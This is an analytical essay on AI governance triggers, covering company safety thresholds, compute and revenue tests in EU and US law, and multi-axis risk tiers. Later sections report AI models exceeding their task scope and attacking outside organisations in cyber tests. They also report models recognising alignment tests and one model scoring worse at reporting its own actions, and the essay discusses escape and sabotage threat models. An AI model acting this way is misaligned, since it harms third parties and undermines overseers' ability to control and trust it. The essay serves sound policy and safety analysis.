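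Safety duties triggered by changes in a system's access do little about dangerous advice, because a user may need only a chat window to get it. Testers have to ask a model about the particular danger to find out whether it can give that advice.

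## Danger-specific thresholds in company policies and laws

Leading AI developers already have frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies that link capability thresholds to safeguards. Most of these thresholds are danger-specific, meaning that each describes an ability that would open one route to severe harm. The frameworks do not rank models by overall skill, breadth, independence or access.

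Anthropic's 2023 policy included one trigger based more on general autonomy than on a specific danger. If a model could copy itself and adapt without human help, the policy automatically required stronger safeguards. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records that the company downgraded this trigger in October 2024 to a "checkpoint", which led only to more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic had concluded that models could reach the original level without needing the stronger safeguards. The October 2024 revision also added a threshold for automating AI research.

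### Three company frameworks

Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and is the fourth revision since version 3.0 in February. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) said in May 2026 that it was still the foundation of the company's approach. Its two levels are High, for abilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, for abilities that could create new ones. Google DeepMind published the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. The table paraphrases their thresholds.

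| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | *Known weapons:* significantly helps people with a basic technical background make or obtain and use them. *New weapons:* can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. | *High:* gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. *Critical:* enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without a person. | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. |
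| Cyberattack | No threshold | *High:* removes bottlenecks to attacking on a large scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. *Critical:* finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without a person. | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. |
| Automated AI research | Can replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation. | *High:* is worth as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. *Critical:* fully automates AI research. | Makes AI progress substantially faster than in the past, or can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI algorithms. |

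Some of these thresholds use a fixed past year as their baseline. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has only the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons assumes a world with only the best AI models of 2023. If testers used this year's tools instead, each new model might add only a little to what its predecessor offered, and a series of models could become very dangerous without any of them reaching the threshold.

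Small changes in wording can also move a threshold. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the threshold for new weapons covered significant help to expert-backed teams with weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Version 3.4 lowers the required harm to a level comparable to COVID-19 but raises the required ability, so that the model must be able to replace one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A model that significantly helped such a team but could not replace a specialist would not meet the new threshold, though it could have met the old one.

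Anthropic's threshold for automated research partly measures the pace of the whole field instead of any one model. Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one, so if "effective" computing power would normally grow 9-fold in a year, it would grow 81-fold instead. Steady progress does not count, even if it would have been much slower without AI's help. The company can also rely on its expectations, so it can meet the threshold before any existing model does. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company did so in November.

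### What the thresholds require

When a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risk before deploying it. For automated research, however, High triggers only stronger security. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release, and it must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

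Google DeepMind recommends a level of security against theft for each threshold, with stricter levels for automated research than for biology or cyberattacks. Before general release, it requires a safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Its tests include alert thresholds so that work on safeguards can start before a model reaches the level of concern.

Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. For known biological and chemical weapons, it plans to keep filters that block dangerous requests, rewards for people who find ways past them, and controls against theft. For new weapons, it will apply protections that are at least as strong and cover more kinds of use. It recommends stricter protections for the industry, with security at roughly the fourth of the research organisation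 RAND's five levels, a level meant to withstand most operations by leading state hackers.

Crossing Anthropic's automated-research threshold requires the company to pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical AI-development work, systematically check its models' behaviour and produce an externally reviewed report. It does not by itself stop development, and the company commits to delays only in narrower cases, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Two companies with similar automated-research thresholds can therefore face very different duties when they cross them.

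The clearest gap in Anthropic's table is the lack of a cyberattack threshold. No level of hacking skill automatically triggers stronger protection under the policy, although the company restricts hacking with its public models and its regular Risk Reports can cover dangers outside the table. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the law to go further and require tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

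Anthropic has one other threshold, which combines several axes. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that can act autonomously and deceptively to a moderate degree. Such a system crosses the threshold if it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. In the near term, Anthropic expects this to apply mainly to AI used inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with its successor's training. Access, autonomy and skill matter here only because together they make this kind of harm possible.

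### The case for naming dangers

Danger-specific thresholds make sense if severe harms depend on identifiable abilities, testers can measure those abilities, and the list of dangers covers most of the risk.

#### Do severe harms need identifiable abilities?

Deliberate attacks fit this description well. For example, a biological attack has known steps, and a threshold can target the step where most attackers would fail. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons does this by focusing on scarce expertise.

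Loss of control is harder to set a capability threshold for, because the harm also depends on what a model tends to do and what it has access to. Gradual harms fit thresholds worst. Mass job losses, for example, could result from millions of ordinary uses, with no single dangerous ability for testers to look for. OpenAI largely leaves such harms out of its framework by tracking only dangers whose effects would be immediate or irreversible.

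#### Can testers measure them?

Testers can measure a model's biology capabilities through trials with novices, and its cybersecurity capabilities by giving it realistic targets to attack. Automated research is much harder to measure. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had reached an earlier version of the threshold for automated research, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like.

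A safety margin would help, but nobody knows how large it should be. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer between tested models and a threshold. The company dropped the number a year later because its methods could not support confident predictions, and instead required an argument that the model was far enough from the threshold. The new requirement reflects the uncertainty better but gives outsiders less to check.

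#### Does the list cover most of the risk?

The companies' lists of severe dangers differ, so they can't all be complete, though some of the differences may reflect disagreement about how severe a danger is. Google DeepMind has a threshold for harmful manipulation, while OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* moves persuasion to other policies. Google's thresholds also cover nuclear and radiological weapons, which OpenAI is still studying and Anthropic's table omits. The lists have also grown. Anthropic added automated research in 2024 and a threshold for stronger weapons programmes in 2025.

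OpenAI's rule for choosing dangers creates a further problem, because a severe danger that nobody can measure gets no threshold. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability must meet all five of OpenAI's criteria: the risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and immediate or irreversible. OpenAI puts less understood dangers in a research category, which includes long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance on tests and the undermining of safeguards. These abilities could matter a great deal for loss of control, and could also make the tests for listed dangers less reliable.

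Attacks on encryption are an example of a danger near the edge of a listed category. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December 2026 the US National Security Agency urged immediate action to upgrade cryptography standards after disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. Finding a flaw in the mathematics of encryption is a different skill from breaking into a network. OpenAI's cyberattack thresholds describe operations, vulnerabilities and exploits, so testers who followed them closely might never ask a model to attack an encryption method. A company could extend the category to include attacks on encryption, but only once someone had thought of them. Rapid progress in general mathematics would probably have been an earlier warning.

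Unlisted dangers also make up a larger share of the remaining risk as safeguards against the listed ones improve. Suppose the listed dangers account for 90% of the risk and safeguards remove 95% of that. The listed dangers then contribute 4.5% of the original risk and the unlisted ones contribute 10%, which is about two thirds of what is left.

Defenders of danger-specific thresholds can reply that general measures other than generality could also decide which models need a search for new dangers. A large rise in overall performance or a very large training run could trigger a search, in which outside specialists would test the model in their own fields. If they found a new way the model could lead to harm, the developer would write a threshold for it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already has a version of this. It names four risks (chemical, biological, radiological and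 nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation) and requires the developers that sign it to look for others.

The reply is good, but a search for unlisted risks has no natural end, and a company that pays for it may prefer to stop early. Having outsiders do the search would help with the incentives, but even then, finding nothing can't show that the unlisted risk is small.

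### Triggers in the EU and American states

Laws usually determine which developers have duties by compute, and often also by company size. They then list dangers that those developers must assess.

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must test the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The legal test for systemic risk is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have them, but its developer can argue that it is an exception.

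The European Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, using criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. They include the model's size, data and compute, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its number of users. Another criterion covers tests of its capabilities, including how many tasks it can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, its autonomy and the tools it can access. The Act therefore includes all four axes, but it sets no weights or cutoffs for tasks, autonomy or tools. For reach, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

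California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as amended, add a revenue test.

| Law | Test for the model | Test for the developer | Examples of duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP, or designated by the Commission | None | Test the model, reduce risks, secure it |
| SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Annual revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents, usually within 15 days |
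| RAISE Act | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Annual revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours |

Illinois has since enacted its own law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

In California, a large developer that meets the compute test must have a framework explaining how it sets thresholds for capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, and the state can fine the developer for not following that framework. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It also lists the ways this could happen, including expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and a model escaping its developer's control. A voluntary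 threshold can thus become enforceable, but the developer still chooses the wording and can comply more easily if the threshold is vague.

### Bills before Congress

Three federal bills would go further than the state laws. Hashim and colleagues report that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up evaluations of advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models. The regulator would therefore decide much of what to measure.

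As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act varied duties such as independent audits and incident reports mainly by the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's later revision of the act is the least prescriptive of the three bills and sets no binding safety standards. The main trigger in Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is a planned release, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

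TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic has drafted a proposal under which the government could block a model that threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. These figures match California's definition of catastrophic risk, which helps determine what a developer must assess. A rough estimate is enough for that purpose, but a decision to block a model would need a much firmer one because the developer would have a strong reason to challenge it.

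### How a fixed line ages

A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as developers learn to get the same ability from less computation. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. For example, scoring 75% on a test of graduate-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost about 0.04 cents.

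That example concerns the cost of running a model, and the compute needed to train one may fall at a different rate. In a worked example in Anthropic's policy, training efficiency triples each year. The table shows, for each rate, how much compute it would take to match a model trained today with 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | After one year | After two years | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough |
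|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years |
| 13-fold | 7.7 × 10²⁴ | 5.9 × 10²³ | 11 months |

At the faster rate, a developer could within a year match a model that only just meets California's test today, using too little training compute to trigger even the EU's presumption. The slower rate seems safer for planning around training compute, but even at that rate the threshold would be outdated within a few years.

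A spending threshold becomes outdated faster than a compute threshold because cheaper chips lower the price of the same computation. New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that covered models costing over $100 million to train. If training costs fell 13-fold a year, a model as capable as a $100 million one would cost about $7.7 million after one year and under $600,000 after two. That version partly addressed this problem by also covering some cheaper models that developers had trained on the outputs of larger ones.

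Whether regulators should raise or lower a compute threshold depends on what it is meant to cover. If it is meant for the most advanced models, it should rise as training runs grow, or it will cover many ordinary ones. If it is meant for every model that can help someone make a biological weapon, it should fall, because models will need less compute to gain that ability while the harm stays the same. Eventually it would be so low that it also covered models from university projects and small companies, most of them harmless. The EU compares models with the most advanced ones, so its standard rises automatically and would gradually exempt models as dangerous as those it covers now.

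A revenue test is a reasonable way to decide which companies can afford an audit, but it doesn't measure anything about a model. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could train one of the world's most capable models and avoid the heaviest duties.

### When duties begin

A duty can begin at training, internal use or release. Duties that begin at release are the easiest to enforce, because a release is public, but some harm can happen earlier. For example, a duty beginning at release would have come too late to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during an evaluation.

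Company policies cover internal use unevenly. OpenAI's Critical level applies during development. Google DeepMind extends its safety cases for automated research to large internal deployments. If Anthropic determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those it has already analysed, it must publish a risk analysis within 30 days. The company can therefore use the model before publishing the analysis.

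California requires a transparency report by the time a developer releases a new frontier model, and large developers must regularly send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute condition or learning that it will. A company that plans a large enough training run may therefore have to give notice before the model exists.

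The EU's power to impose other requirements before release is disputed. The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, an October 2026 article in The Next Web, says the Commission reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that, because of the exemption, the Act does not cover such testing.

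The wording gives these lawyers a strong argument when a model has never been on the EU market. But the exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", and an explanatory recital states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The Commission also treats a model's life as starting with its main training run, which suggests that risk management should begin then. The exclusion for real-world testing doesn't clearly fit an escaped agent, since the company meant the test to stay inside a closed environment. But it would be odd for a company to have fewer duties because its containment failed by accident. A court might have to settle the question, or lawmakers could settle it by making internal use a trigger in its own right.

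*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes US legislation that would require companies to assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally. The government could block either step if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

### A trigger based on a jump

Amodei's essay also proposes that companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. The aim is to stop AI systems from building their successors faster than people can understand them.

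This trigger depends on how much a model improves rather than whether it reaches a fixed level, so it can keep up with progress without anyone predicting what will count as advanced in three years. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Safety and security staff can use the model during the wait, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

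A law would have to define a significant jump and specify what to compare a new model with. Suppose a 10-point rise on some capability index triggers the wait, and a company improves its model by 4 points at a time. If regulators compare each version with the one before, no update triggers the wait. If they compare each version with the last model that completed a wait, the third update triggers a new one, because the total rise is then 12 points. The second rule is better. Regulators would also need to decide whether merely catching up with competitors counts as a jump.

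Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how much the wait would delay automation. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, modelled a wait of 60 to 90 days that started in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, however small. It delayed full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait delayed them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These estimates are very uncertain, and a wait that applied only to large jumps would presumably cause shorter delays.

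A company could still approach a dangerous level of capability slowly, and a waiting period only delays one use of a model. So Amodei also proposes fixed capability thresholds, which would block training or deployment unless safety and security had improved to match. Lifland objects to relying on these thresholds to slow AI development and prefers a cap on the compute companies use for AI research. With such a cap, a regulator could limit the pace of development without first agreeing with a company about what its model can do.

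## Which axis tracks risk best

No single axis reliably ranks systems by danger, so some researchers combine several. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, does this in *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (February 2025). The proposal counts how many of three properties a system has to a high degree: autonomy, generality and intelligence (meaning competence at tasks).

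### Counting strong properties

| Tier | Trigger | Duties for training | Duties for deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three | None | None |
| 1 | Strong in one | None | National authorities audit the system's safety and try to make it misbehave |
| 2 | Strong in two | Register with a national authority | Authorities approve an assessment that keeps the risk of major harm below a set level |
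| 3 | Strong in all three | An authority approves a safety and security plan in advance | Authorities certify a mathematical proof that the system meets its specifications, including a kill switch nobody can remove |
| 4 | Over 10²⁷ FLOP to train, or over 10²⁰ FLOP per second to run | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the cap | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the cap |

The institute puts AlphaFold in Tier 1 because it beats every human at predicting protein shapes but is neither general nor autonomous. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, is also in Tier 1 because, although it could attempt many tasks, it was inaccurate and reasoned poorly. OpenAI's later o3 model is in Tier 2 because it is general and can answer doctoral-level science questions.

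Aguirre, one of the institute's founders, explained a month later why combining generality, autonomy and competence is dangerous. A narrow system can surprise people only within its field, but a general one can do kinds of things its developers didn't expect. If a system only provides information, a user still decides whether to act on it, while an autonomous system acts without that check. A highly competent system is also likely to succeed at what it tries. Weakness in any of these properties is therefore a safeguard, and a Tier 3 system has none of these safeguards. The institute adds that such a system could be copied, run faster than a person and perhaps improve itself, so it would be more dangerous than any human with the same abilities.

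This is a persuasive account of why the combination is dangerous, but it does not show that a system with only one or two of the properties is safe. The definitions also have some odd results. The institute lists MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learns to play games, as strong in both generality and intelligence, which puts it in Tier 2 with o3, one tier above AlphaFold. A general model counts as intelligent only if it matches experts across a broad range of tasks, so one that matched expert virologists but did badly at most other work would stay in Tier 1.

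Tier 3 would be close to a ban on deployment. The leading agents of late 2026 arguably belong there, since they have expert-level skills in many fields and can finish some week-long tasks alone. But the institute itself describes today's neural networks as unverifiable, and hopes AI will soon write software that people can verify instead.

Tier 4 uses compute instead of counting a model's properties. When Aguirre wrote, leading models took about 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so the training cap was 10 to 100 times higher. The cap on running speed was closer, since Aguirre estimates that o3 would have needed around 10²⁰ FLOP per second to solve a set of abstract puzzles as fast as a person. So a Tier 2 model could reach the Tier 4 limit just because someone ran it on more hardware.

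### Stages and profiles

In 2024 OpenAI described progress towards AGI in five stages, and the axis changes from stage to stage. Chatbots can converse, reasoners solve problems well, agents take actions, innovators help invent things, and the last stage, organizations, covers AI that can do the work of a whole organization.

The stages are a reasonable forecast of the order in which new abilities would arrive, but a system can have a later ability without the earlier ones. A simple trading program takes actions without being able to converse or reason, and AlphaFold helps scientists make discoveries without being an agent. A law that attached stricter duties to each later stage would have to specify whether a system must have the abilities of the first two stages to qualify for the third. If it must, a reckless agent that reasoned badly could escape the duties for agents.

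Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate each property separately and call the result an "agentic profile". They use four properties: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy is an agent's ability to affect its environment. It depends on how much control the agent has there and how much that environment matters to people:

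| Agent's impact | Simulated environment | Mediated environment | Physical environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

In a mediated environment, an agent can affect the outside world only through people, as a chatbot does when someone follows its advice. Counting this influence is an advantage over a list of tools, because a model with no tools can still score above zero if it helps a poisoner. But neither of the last two columns clearly covers an agent that transfers money or breaks into a server, since it needs no human intermediary and handles no physical object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the scores as a starting point that needs refinement for particular sectors.

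Goal complexity ranges from having no goal to setting new goals without limit. One proposed measure is the length of task an agent can reliably complete, compared with the time or steps a person needs. METR's time horizons measure much the same thing, so the same test result could count towards autonomy in one scheme and goal complexity in another.

A profile keeps information that a total would lose. For example, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy undesirable unless an agent's efficacy is contained, its capabilities are significantly limited and it is robustly aligned, meaning it reliably acts as people intend. A regulator could likewise use the autonomy rating to set human oversight and the efficacy rating to set limits on access. It would still need a way to combine the ratings for a single decision, such as whether to allow a release.

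### Four rules for combining scores

Suppose a regulator scores five systems on each of the four axes, from 0 (very low) to 3 (very high). The scores below are invented. We can combine each system's scores using four different rules. The first counts the axes on which the system scores at least 2, and the others take its lowest score, its highest score or the product of its four scores.

| System | Performance | Generality | Autonomy | Affordances | Count | Minimum | Maximum | Product |
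|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological design tool | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Chat model without tools | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Same model as a connected agent | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 54 |
| Internal AI research fleet | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 54 |
| Driverless car | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Counting strengths ranks the self-driving car above the biological design tool, because the car drives well and without a human, while the tool has only one strength. But the count doesn't measure how much harm each strength could do. A car crash usually kills a few people at most, while the design tool might help someone start a pandemic.

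The Future of Life Institute could reply that its tiers mainly track how hard a system is to control, and that a biological tool in Tier 1 would still need a safety audit. The ranking could also match expected harm. Suppose a fleet of driverless cars kills ten people a year, and a pandemic would kill ten million. If the tool adds a one-in-a-million chance of such a pandemic each year, it also causes ten expected deaths a year. If the added chance is one in ten thousand, it causes a thousand. Nobody can currently estimate that chance well enough to say which system causes more expected harm, and the count does not help.

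The count also depends on how someone divides the axes. *Defining AI Agents* uses five dimensions, including learning and coherence over time. A system strong in both would gain two points, although neither is a separate axis in the table.

The minimum is high only for systems with no weak axis, so it suits harms that require strength on every axis. It is a poor rule for other harms, because it gives the biological tool, the chat model and the car the same score as a pocket calculator. A developer could also give a research fleet the lowest score by cutting its generality to zero, even if the fleet could still do dangerous work in one field.

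Using the maximum has the opposite problem. All five systems score 3, so they would all face the strictest duties. A very cautious regulator might accept this for a first review, reasoning that any extreme score deserves a look. But a chess program would also score 3, and the regulator couldn't use the rule to decide which system to examine first.

Multiplying the scores reflects the idea that skill, breadth, independence and access make one another more dangerous. But a single zero makes the whole product zero. A scale from 1 to 4 would fix that, but the products would then be 4 for the biological tool, 12 for the chat model, 24 for the car and 192 for each of the other two, which would put the tool last. The products also look more precise than the scores justify, since nothing shows that a score of 3 is three times as dangerous as a score of 1.

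Three of the rules rank the connected agent and the research fleet equally at the top, which seems reasonable, although the two need different safeguards. The agent needs limits on what it can do to outsiders, and the fleet needs checks on whether it tampers with the models it helps build.

A chess program would score the same as the biological design tool (3, 0, 0, 0), so any formula based on these four numbers must put them in the same tier. To separate them, the regulator has to know what each system is good at.

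Two versions of one biological tool, one trained on filtered data and one not, could also have identical scores on all four axes but differ in how much they help someone make a weapon. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported in October 2026 that filtering the training data of openly available protein models was an effective and selective safeguard, though fine-tuning might undo it.

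### Which axis fits which harm

For deliberate misuse, a system's performance at the harmful task and its public availability matter most. Breadth also helps a novice who needs help with many steps. Permission to act alone matters much less.

Accidents depend more on access and on how closely people check the system. Better performance can lower or raise the risk, because a more competent system makes fewer mistakes on a given task, but people also trust it with more important tasks.

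Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives some of the best evidence that access matters. In four cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet. Without that connection, the same attempts could have reached only test machines. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe. That is reassuring, but it does not show how often connected tests cause harm, because the search was broad and many of the transcripts would have involved no internet access.

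Combining the axes makes most sense for loss of control. To escape its operators and stay free, a system would have to plan well, deal with unfamiliar obstacles, keep working without help and obtain resources. A serious weakness in any of these could stop it, so its lowest score on any axis is a reasonable guide to the risk. Low affordances offer the least protection, because a capable system might gain more access than its operators gave it.

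Economic disruption depends mainly on performance and generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect agents that combine generality with complex goals to be able to replace some human labour. Such a system needs little special access. For example, a model that drafts good contracts in a chat window could reduce demand for junior lawyers. The size of the effect would also depend on price and on how many employers adopt the system, and none of the four axes measures either. Protection against theft would not prevent these job losses, so a tier meant for economic disruption would need different duties, such as reporting how businesses use the system.

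### The six tests

The table rates the four axes and danger-specific thresholds on the six tests of a good trigger. The ratings are judgments based on the evidence for each axis.

| Test | Performance | Generality | Autonomy | Affordances | Danger-specific thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises with expected harm | Poor: chess programs rank near the top | Poor: dangerous narrow tools rank near the bottom | Fair: fewer checks let more errors through, but criminals can supervise their own tools | Fair: access affects direct damage, but advice needs only a chat window | Good for listed dangers, poor for others |
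| Measurable before harm is possible | Fair: before release, but only after some training | Fair: the same, but with many more tests | Fair for ability, poor for permission, which users can change later | Fair: covers only planned access | Fair: before release, if testers know what to look for |
| Measurable reliably | Fair: prompts and comparison groups change scores | Poor: task lists and weights change the result | Poor: results vary with the tasks and the success rate required | Good for listing access, poor for weighting it | Fair: hacking is easier to test than automated research |
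| Checkable by outsiders | Fair: customers can retest a public model | Fair: customers can do this too, at greater cost | Fair for ability, poor for permission in private use | Fair with the operator's records, poor without them | Fair: testers may need a model without safeguards |
| Hard to game | Poor: developers can choose easy tests | Poor: failing one domain can lower the score | Poor: an approval button can lower the level | Fair: inspectors can compare an inventory with logs | Fair: a clear threshold helps, but vague wording leaves room for argument |
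| Stays valid after release | Fair: better software can raise scores | Fair: fine-tuning can add skills | Poor: one setting can change permission | Poor: users can add tools at any time | Fair: the threshold keeps its meaning, but a model may cross it later |

Adding up the ratings would be a mistake because the first test, whether an axis rises with harm, matters more than the others. If an axis fails that test, measuring it accurately only places systems in the wrong tiers more consistently. Danger-specific thresholds do best on this test because they include what a system's skill is for, which the four scores leave out.

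Capability thresholds can also work under uncertainty. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI could not rule out that its coming Astra model had reached the Critical level for cyberattack. The company expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI treated doubt about the threshold as a reason for stronger protection, so it could act without an exact measurement. This approach is safer than waiting for proof, but it could impose heavy burdens if a test were too weak to ever rule anything out.

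The case for danger-specific thresholds is weaker if the main concern is dangers that nobody has listed. Generality's poor rating on the first test would then matter less, because generality would be used to decide which systems need a wide search for dangers. Affordances, despite their mixed ratings, are also more useful when a duty applies to a particular deployment, because the deployer can look up what the system has access to.

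### Propensity, the missing variable

All these measures describe what a system can do, is allowed to do or can access. They leave out propensity, which is what it tends to do. Two agents with the same skills and tools could belong to the same tier even if one respected the limits of its task and the other regularly ignored them.

#### Fewer attacks, more suspicion

In a UK AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately enabled internet access, and that the model ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic uses for general releases. The model's skill and access made these actions possible, but they do not explain why it went outside its task.

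Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident for UK AISI using simulated tools, then tested eight models in 100 similar scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted to attack an outside party in 60% of the new runs. Three newer Claude models, including Mythos 5.1, did so in at most 1% of runs. Mythos 5.1 is presumably at least as capable as Mythos 5, so a tier based on capability would have ranked it as high or higher, even though it attempted attacks far less often.

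The newer models also suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test. In Anthropic's own simulation of a different incident, two of the newer models took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5, but still "at concerning rates".

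Capability can also distort these tests. When Mythos 5 did not complete an attack, its written reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles rather than possible harm. A weaker model might meet more obstacles and so appear better behaved, even though it would attack if it could. This may partly explain why attack rates rose with capability between some of the earlier models.

A test of propensity has to give the model a realistic task and observe what it does, because asking the model what it would do is not enough. In the replay, Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when questioned separately, it said an attack would harm a real person.

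#### The release OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI has based a release decision on alignment test results. In September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*. Kanchwala (2026) adds in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised task and one on reporting the actions it had taken.

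According to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), OpenAI had expected GPT-6.1 Astra to do more complex tasks with less human help. The model would probably have ranked higher than its predecessor on performance and autonomy. Higher rankings could have justified closer scrutiny, but they could not have shown that the model's conduct had worsened.

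The earlier GPT-6 Astra faced both kinds of trigger. Uncertainty about its hacking ability led to stronger security, and OpenAI also set up an alignment evaluation that could block its internal use. Strong hacking skills are a reason to guard a model against theft even if it behaves perfectly, and a tendency to exceed its instructions is a separate reason to restrict it.

#### How to use a test of conduct

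Propensity also does badly on some of the six tests. *UK AISI's Investigating models for misalignment* describes misalignment evaluations as "still nascent". A model's behaviour can change with the task, and a model that recognises it is being evaluated may pass by behaving unusually well.

For now, bad test results should probably affect safety duties more than good ones. Harmful conduct in a realistic test should lead to investigation and tighter limits. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such conduct as important evidence even if the model states that its environment is simulated. Good conduct should not yet exempt a highly capable model from other duties, because testers cannot rule out that it behaved well only because it suspected it was being tested.

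### Missing evidence of harm

Researchers do not yet have the data to show how strongly any of the axes predicts harm. The Future of Life Institute's proposal gives reasons for its tiers but no data linking the number of strong properties to past harms. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call efficacy only a "loose proxy" for an agent's causal power, which is itself an indirect measure of harm.

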